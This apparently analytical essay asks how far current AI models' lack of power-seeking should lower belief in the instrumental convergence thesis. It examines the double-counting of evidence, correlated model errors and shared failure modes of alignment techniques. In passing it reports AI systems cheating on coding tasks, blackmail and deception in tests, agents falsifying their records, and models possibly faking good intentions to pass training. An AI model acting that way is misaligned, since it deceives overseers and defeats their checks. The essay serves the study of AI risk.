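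Some researchers reject the counting argument, which says that training will probably produce a schemer because a great many goals would lead a model to scheme and only a few would lead it to behave honestly. They apply the same reasoning to a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Vastly more functions fit those 992 examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and add correctly, so the reasoning implies that the network will fail on new problems, but networks do learn to add. Alexander Turner, who led the 2021 work on reshuffled rewards, has also become a critic of counting arguments. On his website, turntrout, he writes that the alignment field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas".

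According to later comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger responded to the parody by arguing that we should count networks rather than functions, because many more networks implement a simple function than a complicated one. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't imply that a network will acquire the goal its developers had in mind.

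One commenter tested this against a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The model learned the wrong goal, going right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Another commenter objected that a model that understood its own situation could pass any such training, whatever its goal, by deliberately giving the right answers. The same commenter conceded that if such deception is not a realistic possibility, counting arguments are negligible evidence for doom.

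To support their one-in-a-thousand estimate for scheming, Belrose and Pope need reasons to think it unlikely, in addition to defeating one argument for it. They offer a few. One is that scheming seems to require chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard for networks that work like collections of shallower ones. This is less persuasive now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Their estimate also covers only scheming, which is narrower than power-seeking because a model can seek power openly. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent in a separate essay.

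### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, relies mainly on the explanation from goals in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says the classic argument assumes an AI with a single narrow goal that it pursues by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from their training text. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal.

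He therefore rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles", but he still considers it a real risk. He cites deception and blackmail in tests, and expects AI systems to behave more coherently as they take on longer tasks. He also thinks hidden faults are especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will be able to take many more actions. He is fairly optimistic that training a model's character will hold up in new situations, though he says no one can know for sure.

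Amodei adds that a model might seek power because it picked up a power-hungry persona from fiction. In the probability model, this possibility raises q, the chance that a system seeks power even if the thesis is false. A reader who agrees with him should lower her credence in the strong version of the thesis, but she should still expect some power-seeking and count it as weaker support for the thesis when it happens.

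### Readers who expect it to end

A reader who replied to agarriga summarised the optimistic argument: artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be a language model, current language models don't seek power, current training seems unlikely to make them seek it, and therefore AGI won't seek it either. The reader basically agreed with everything except the conclusion, arguing that good behaviour is just evidence that current models aren't AGI and that true AGI will be a "dramatic phase change". The reader therefore attributed the absence of power-seeking to low capability and expected it to end with AGI.

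A critic of Amodei's essay also thought it was no coincidence that current systems don't seek power and have little ability to get it. The critic called instrumental convergence a fact about the world that helps to explain economics, markets, biology and computer security. That defends the weak version, which Amodei had not denied. But the critic then claimed that an AI with no tendency to seek power would not be powerful enough to do what people want from it. The critic added that even if someone built a powerful AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

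A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might see that taking over the world would, in theory, help it finish a piece of software, but still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the software exists. The critic replied that this could be true but didn't change their position.

That response makes sense if the critic's real claim is that somebody will build a power-seeking AI. Suppose each of 20 developers independently has a 10 percent chance of building one. The chance that at least one of them does is 88 percent, even though the typical system does not seek power. Good behaviour by typical systems is therefore weak evidence against this claim. The claim also goes beyond the strong version, which is about AI systems that developers build in the ordinary way.

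Other pessimists credit early training, when a model learns to imitate text, but expect longer reinforcement learning gradually to wear this restraint away.

A reader commenting on agarriga's post described updating in both directions. The reader had been surprised by how well ChatGPT behaved and had moved significantly away from the older arguments. The reader later concluded that early models had behaved well because they couldn't pursue anything coherently for long, and that misbehaviour had become more common with OpenAI's o1 and its successors, whose training applied more pressure to get results. In reply, agarriga said that this pressure had kept growing since o1 while misbehaviour had declined.

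Later results are less favourable. Another reader cited Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 percent of the time even when the prompt asked it to report such tasks. METR also detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating is not always power-seeking, but these results are evidence against a steady decline in misbehaviour.

### Different claims about different systems

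The table compares what these readers rely on and what they are arguing about.

| Reader | Main explanation of good behaviour | Does the reader expect it to last? | Claim at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| agarriga | Training | Yes, if models supervise their successors | Strong version, for descendants of today's models |
| Barnett and colleagues | Training | Yes, with repeated correction | AI will kill everyone |
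| Belrose and Pope | Goals that reflect the training data | Yes | Scheming will emerge spontaneously |
| Amodei | Goals and training | Probably, with work | Strong version, as a result from first principles |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training to seem friendly | No | AI will kill everyone |
| The reader who replied to agarriga | Low capability | No | Strong version, for true AGI |
| The critic of Amodei | Low capability | No | Weak version, and that someone will build a power-seeking AI |
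| Pessimists who credit imitation | Early training | No | Strong version, after longer reinforcement learning |

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely the absence of power-seeking would be if AI had alien goals. Most of the other disagreements are about which claim is in dispute or whether future systems will resemble present ones. The reader who replied to agarriga even accepted that current training is unlikely to produce power-seeking.

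Suppose, for illustration, that the absence is evidence only about systems of today's kind, and that a reader's credence in the strong version stays at 0.60 for any other kind. Her overall credence is then an average of her credences for the two kinds, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that the first very capable systems will be of today's kind. The absence therefore lowers her overall credence more if she thinks this is likely.

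| Probability that very capable systems will be of today's kind | Credence if the likelihood ratio is 0.9 | Credence if the likelihood ratio is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.577 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.587 | 0.436 |
| 0.1 | 0.597 | 0.567 |

Two people who agree on a likelihood ratio of 0.25 can end up with probabilities of 0.305 and 0.567 if they disagree about how closely current models resemble future ones. The exact ratio hardly matters to someone who doubts the resemblance, so she can accept the whole argument about current models and barely change her mind.

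She does need grounds for that doubt. Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar in form to today's language models, and wrote in January 2026 that it could be only one or two years away. The sooner it arrives, the less time developers have to replace their methods, so anyone who expects it soon should think a fairly close resemblance likely. In the comments on the post, agarriga argued that developers will keep the early training on text because it is a cheap way to make later learning more efficient. But a similar design does not guarantee similar behaviour. Pessimists who attribute the absence of power-seeking to imitation expect different training to change the same kind of model, so for them the 0.9 in the first row would have to be the probability that both its design and its motives stay similar.

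### The argument from private thoughts

In the post, agarriga anticipates the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over, and argues that they are also too weak to hide their plans unless someone trains them to. They reason in writing before they act, and nobody has seen them scheming to take over the world in that reasoning. If low capability were the only obstacle, we should find such thoughts, as the critic under *the void* also argued.

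One reader replied that it would be strange to seriously consider taking over the world without anything like the power to do it. Responding to a similar doubt, agarriga said that models have read about instrumental convergence and should at least consider it. Another reader pointed out that people don't always foresee their own disloyalty. For example, an employee may sincerely promise his boss he'll get something done and later find himself goofing off.

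The incidents of summer 2026 partly support agarriga's view, because investigators learned a lot about the motives of OpenAI's agents from their written reasoning. But those agents also found ways to falsify their records, and the written reasoning of later models may reveal less about their motives.

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it justifies only a small update. In the base model, the probability that low capability is the only obstacle is 0.0625. If every system held back only by low capability would visibly think about seeking power, finding neither the thought nor the act lowers credence in the thesis to 0.568. If only half of them would, credence falls to 0.576. Training or unsuitable goals could explain the missing thoughts as well as they explain the missing acts. The post's large update therefore depends on its other claim, that the effect of training will last.

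### The argument that current models are not yet general intelligence

One reply is that good behaviour shows only that current models aren't AGI. This raises the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction may be due to either the theory or an assumption used to test it. If the instrumental convergence thesis is simplified to say that any AGI will seek power, ignoring training and goals, then the absence of power-seeking shows that either the thesis is false or current models aren't AGI.

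| Prior probability that current models are AGI | That probability after the absence | Credence in the thesis after the absence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.574 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.130 |

The reply is convincing for someone who already had good reasons to think that current models fall far short of AGI, but it gets weaker as models do more of what people once expected only AGI to do. Anyone who raises the threshold for AGI each time a capable model doesn't seek power is in effect making power-seeking part of the definition of AGI. The thesis would then be true by definition and predict nothing. To avoid this, its defenders need to say in advance what else would mark the phase change, such as a certain ability to plan.

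In reply, agarriga said the argument was meant to be causal, not a simple extrapolation from present models to future ones. It holds that each model will be only a little smarter than the last, so a well-behaved model can supervise its successor's training and pick out good values from what the successor has learned by reading. Since today's models are well behaved, their successors will be too, and so on indefinitely.

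Mathematical induction of this kind works only if every step holds. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving good values, the chance that good values would survive ten independent handovers would be about 60 percent, and twenty about 36 percent. At 99 percent per handover, the chance for ten would be about 90 percent. People could improve these odds by correcting bad handovers, but a supervisor may miss faults it shares with its successor. Amodei raises a similar worry about using AI systems to keep one another in check, because companies train them by similar methods, which may all fail in the same way.

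agarriga admitted that the induction is wrong as it stands because the process might not be stable. The remaining hope is that good values are a large enough target that small errors will not matter. The original respondent still disagreed, but accepted that the causal argument was different from simple extrapolation and said the post had relied on the causal argument without stating it.

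## Counting the same reassurance twice

People who find the behaviour of current models reassuring often have several reasons. They may say that the instrumental convergence thesis now looks doubtful, that training evidently works, and that models seem to have harmless goals. If all three reasons rest on the observation that models seldom seek power, they are a single piece of evidence, and someone who lowers her estimate of the danger once for each is double-counting it.

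### One absence, three updates

The most important conclusion in practice is a forecast about later systems. Suppose the limits on capability and planning horizon lift, while training and goals keep whatever effect they have now. In the base model, later systems will then seek power if the thesis is true and neither training nor goals prevent it. The probability of this, before considering evidence from how models behave, is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15.

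The absence of power-seeking in current AI systems rules out only the possibility that the instrumental convergence thesis is true and nothing is blocking power-seeking today. The remaining possibilities gain its probability in proportion to how likely each was before.

| State of affairs | Probability before | Probability after the absence |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis false | 0.40 | 0.416 |
| Thesis true; training, goals or both block power-seeking | 0.45 | 0.468 |
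| Thesis true; only low capability, a short horizon or both block it | 0.1125 | 0.117 |
| Thesis true; nothing blocks it | 0.0375 | 0 |

Later systems will seek power in the last two rows, so the forecast falls from 0.15 to 0.117.

Now suppose that someone takes the question in parts. She first asks whether the absence counts against the thesis. Training is the only other explanation she thinks of, so her credence in the thesis falls from 0.60 to 0.429. Next she asks whether training works. This time the only other explanation she considers is low capability, with a probability of 0.5. The absence is then certain if training blocks power-seeking and has a probability of 0.5 if it doesn't, so her credence in training rises from 0.50 to 0.667. She does the same for goals. Her forecast is now

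0.429 × 0.333 × 0.333 = 0.048

which is less than half of what it should be.

Each of these updates would have done little harm alone, and with only the first, her forecast would have been 0.107. But together they greatly exaggerate the evidence. If later systems are going to seek power, there is a 75 percent chance that low capability or a short horizon is stopping the present ones, so the absence of power-seeking now should multiply the odds of later power-seeking by 0.75. She has in effect multiplied them by 0.28, as if she had made the same observation more than four times on unrelated systems.

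Allowing for all the rival explanations each time does not fix the problem. After the absence, the correct credences are 0.584 that the thesis is true and 0.519 each that training and goals are blocking power-seeking. Multiplying to find the probability that the thesis is true and neither is blocking it gives 0.584 × 0.481 × 0.481, or 0.135, which is too high because the absence has linked the claims, as in explaining away. If the thesis is true, something must be blocking power-seeking, so training and goals are each a little more likely to be doing so than they would be otherwise.

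The 0.117 figure also depends on the base model's assumptions. If low capability and a short horizon always held or failed together, the correct forecast would be 0.081, which is still well above 0.048.

### Many models, few observations

The number of well-behaved models can make the evidence seem stronger than it is, and so can the number of conversations. Barnett and colleagues, for example, mentioned the millions of people who use AI every day. But companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so if one model behaves well, the others may well do so for the same reason.

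A standard formula converts correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of observations and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. The average of n independent measurements has 1/n of the variance of a single one. If the measurements are correlated, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have this same variance.

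Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation | Ten models are worth | A thousand models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when estimates have correlated errors, the limits on the precision and value of their information "tend to be remarkably low".

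The value of 0.8 is illustrative, but researchers have measured correlations nearly as high between language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The errors of human forecasters in a crowd usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro suggests shared training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

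Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

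These studies measured mistakes, not power-seeking, so they show only that models from different companies can have a lot in common. Their findings also differ on how much the company matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models give the same wrong answers more often if they share a developer or an architecture. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent models.

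Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of a group of six leading models from 1.88 to 3.83 by adding five weaker ones. This would not work as well for power-seeking, because low capability could explain a weak model's good behaviour. But the two Gemini models in Instrumental Choices took far more shortcuts than the other eight, so whatever restrains models is not the same in all of them. A correlation of 0.8 may therefore be too high for small-scale power-seeking.

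A shared measuring method can also make models look alike. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 among thirteen AI judges on two human-labelled datasets, but 0.71 on a third labelled by GPT-4. If one AI judge scores every model in a test of power-seeking, a blind spot in that judge could hide power-seeking in all of them.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between a single model's answers to different questions when the answers were sampled independently, but did find one when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A million separate conversations with one model may therefore be close to a million independent samples of its behavior, which would give a very precise estimate of how often it seeks power. But they all involve the same training and goals, so they add very little evidence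 about why the rate is low.

### Limits of the formula

The effective number measures the precision of an average, not the strength of evidence for a hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues warn that their result of 3.5 for a group of ten judges does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the group.

In the base model, if ten AI systems all share the same conditions, their good behaviour lowers credence in the thesis to 0.584, the same as one system's would. If each has its own independent set of conditions, credence falls to 0.440. If there is an 80 percent chance that all ten share the same conditions and a 20 percent chance that each has its own, the correlation between their behaviour given the thesis is 0.8, and credence falls to 0.562. Using the formula as a shortcut, which counts the absence as 1.2 independent observations, gives 0.581. This is much closer than treating the systems as independent,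 but it isn't exact, because the same correlation can arise in different ways.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. For the nine judges, Kohli used a method that doesn't need this assumption and got 2.16 instead of 2.18. Hossain and colleagues found that the assumption can matter more when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, because the average correlation can then fall even as the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

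If no model ever seeks power, there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation, so we have to estimate r from what we know about the models' shared data and methods. This r should be the correlation that remains if we assume the thesis is true. If the thesis is false, all the models may behave well for that reason, and their agreement is then part of what we are trying to learn.

### Lowering each premise in turn

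We can also count the same evidence more than once in an argument with several steps. Carlsmith states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones are true, whereas Thorstad restates the premises without that condition. This choice affects how we should update our confidence in each premise.

This shortened version of the argument uses illustrative numbers. The probability is 0.5 that developers build powerful misaligned systems, 0.6 that such systems seek power if built, and 0.4 that they disempower humanity if they seek power, so the probability that all three premises are true is 0.12. Suppose the probability of seeing no power-seeking today is 0.75 if the first two premises are true and 1 otherwise. The last column shows the result of applying the 0.75 ratio to every premise.

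| Premise | Before | Correct value after the absence | After applying 0.75 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build misaligned systems | 0.5 | 0.459 | 0.429 |
| Those systems seek power | 0.6 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| They disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.076 |

The absence of power-seeking can justify lowering more than one premise. It is some evidence against misaligned systems, because such systems might have sought power by now. It is also evidence that such systems, if they come, will not seek power. But the third premise already assumes that they do, and in this example models' good behaviour today has no further bearing on whether they would succeed, so the 0.4 should not change. Someone who halved every premise because models behave well would end up at 0.015.

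Yudkowsky describes a related mistake, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people break an event into many stages and get a probability that is far too low. According to the passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the probability of each later stage should assume that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. He thinks Silver probably estimated the later stages using his original view of Trump, not the view he would have held after seeing Trump win the earlier ones. *the multiple stage fallacy* also includes his point that people rarely update far enough on a success they only imagine.

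To assess the third premise, we similarly have to assume that systems have begun to seek power even though their predecessors seldom did. If they have, their predecessors' good behaviour was a poor guide to what came later, so a reader who cites it as a reason to expect the new systems to fail to gain power has not really made that assumption.

### Safety arguments with several legs

Engineers faced a similar problem with safety-critical software. An assessor may need to be confident that a safety system will fail less than once in a thousand uses, and one kind of evidence may not be enough. The usual remedy is an argument with two or more "legs", such as a long run of failure-free tests and a proof that the program meets its specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that two heads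 are better than one.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a simple safety argument with two legs, testing and a proof. The tests depend on an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each output was correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Either could be wrong, and whoever got the specification wrong may well have got the oracle wrong too.

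In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the safety claim. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, gives 0.014, but the full model gave 0.045. The second leg removed almost two thirds of the doubt, but the remaining doubt was three times what multiplying gives. With other assumptions, the second leg added much less. The proof alone left a doubt of 0.12, the tests alone 0.074, and both together 0.062.

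Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a second favourable leg lowered confidence. In one, the tests alone raised confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.9996, and the proof alone raised it to 0.966, but both together raised it only to 0.967. The proof was very unlikely to succeed here if the specification was correct, so its success suggested that the specification was wrong. The probability of a faulty specification was 0.04 percent after the tests and rose to nearly 4 percent when the proof was added. Since a faulty specification usually went with a faulty oracle, the test results also became less trustworthy. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether such cases arise when real experts judge real systems.

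A long run of software tests without failures may mean that the program is reliable or that the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, misses failures. Likewise, a clean record in AI testing may mean that a model doesn't seek power or that testers can't detect it when it does. A second clean test adds little reassurance if it relies on the same means of detection as the first.

Littlewood and Wright also conclude that there is no standard way to combine two legs modelled separately. The model has to include the links between them from the start. The same applies to the forecast of later power-seeking, where multiplying credences that were each correct on their own gave 0.135 instead of 0.117.

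### Safety measures that fail together

AI companies often use several layers of protection, hoping that if one fails another will hold. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If each of ten layers has a 0.1 probability of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one in ten when the layers always fail together.

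Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having many layers. Suppose each of ten layers fails with probability 0.1, but there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten at once. The chance of total failure is then about 1 percent, a hundred million times higher than if the layers were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that the three cheapest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system. All three could fail if models learned early to fake good intentions, if they generalised from their training in dangerous ways, or if judging work turned out to be nearly as hard as doing it. Techniques with different weaknesses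 exist, but many are expensive or unproven. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they do not estimate how likely the shared failures are.

Suppose a company trains a model with two kinds of feedback, sees that the model does not seek power, and concludes that each method works and would be enough if the other failed. It has then counted one observation twice, once for each method. A model that had learned to fake good intentions would get past both methods and look just as well behaved. The observation is some evidence that at least one method works, but it gives little reason to think that one would still work if the other failed.

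### The same mistake in reverse

Defenders of the thesis can make each of these errors in the opposite direction. In the base model, learning that one blocking condition holds returns credence in the thesis from 0.584 to 0.60, because that condition fully explains the absence. Learning that a second condition holds should change nothing. But a defender who repeats the same upward correction for each of four explanations will end up at 0.645, treating evidence that counts slightly against the thesis as support for it.

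A defender of the thesis may also explain away the good behaviour of many different systems one at a time. Suppose she has a separate explanation for each of five systems, and each explanation has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that if the thesis is true and an explanation is wrong, the system it covers would have sought power. The chance that all five explanations are right is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so she should lower her credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.33 rather than set every case aside because it is probably explained.

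Counting incidents separately when they share a cause overstates the evidence for the thesis, just as counting similar models as independent overstates the evidence against it. Suppose ordinary causes such as reward hacking produce an apparent case of power-seeking half the time, whether or not the thesis is true. One such case raises the forecast of later power-seeking from 0.15 to 0.18, and three independent cases would raise it to 0.26. If the same fault in training caused all three, they count as one, and the forecast should stay at 0.18.

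Hossain and colleagues show how easily double counting can change a conclusion. They tested whether AI judges preferred one set of answers to another, first counting each judge's vote as a separate observation and then counting each pair of answers once. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, only the first method found a significant difference. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are like the votes, because they did not act independently. Their number is good evidence that the behaviour was not a freak event, but they are not 700 separate confirmations of instrumental convergence.

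### Updating once

Both kinds of error come from updating several beliefs separately on the same evidence. The remedy is to update all the combinations of beliefs together, once:

1. List the combinations that matter, such as "the thesis is true and only low capability blocks power-seeking", and give each a probability. Include any links between the conditions.
2. For each combination, estimate how probable the whole body of evidence would be, with clean records and incidents taken together and shared causes allowed for.
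3. Multiply each combination's probability by that estimate, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Find the probability of any conclusion by adding up the combinations in which it is true.
5. When new evidence arrives, start from the updated probabilities and ask how likely the new evidence was, given everything already counted.

The table of four states of affairs at the start of this section is a short version of this. After updating on the absence, its two middle rows add up to a credence of 0.584 in the thesis, and the third row alone gives the forecast of 0.117. Each number can be calculated without the other.

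One finding can affect two conclusions very differently. Suppose investigators establish that neither low capability nor a short horizon is blocking power-seeking in a model that still behaves well, which removes the third row. Credence in the thesis falls only to 0.529, but the forecast probability of later power-seeking falls to 0, because the forecast assumes that training and goals will keep whatever effect they have now. The forecast is only as reliable as that assumption, and the model's good behaviour can't be used again to support it.

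People who don't want to assign numbers can still check their reasons by asking which they would believe if they had never heard how models behave. A company's records of how it trained a model would pass this test, but the claim that its training works would fail if the only evidence is that the model doesn't seek power.
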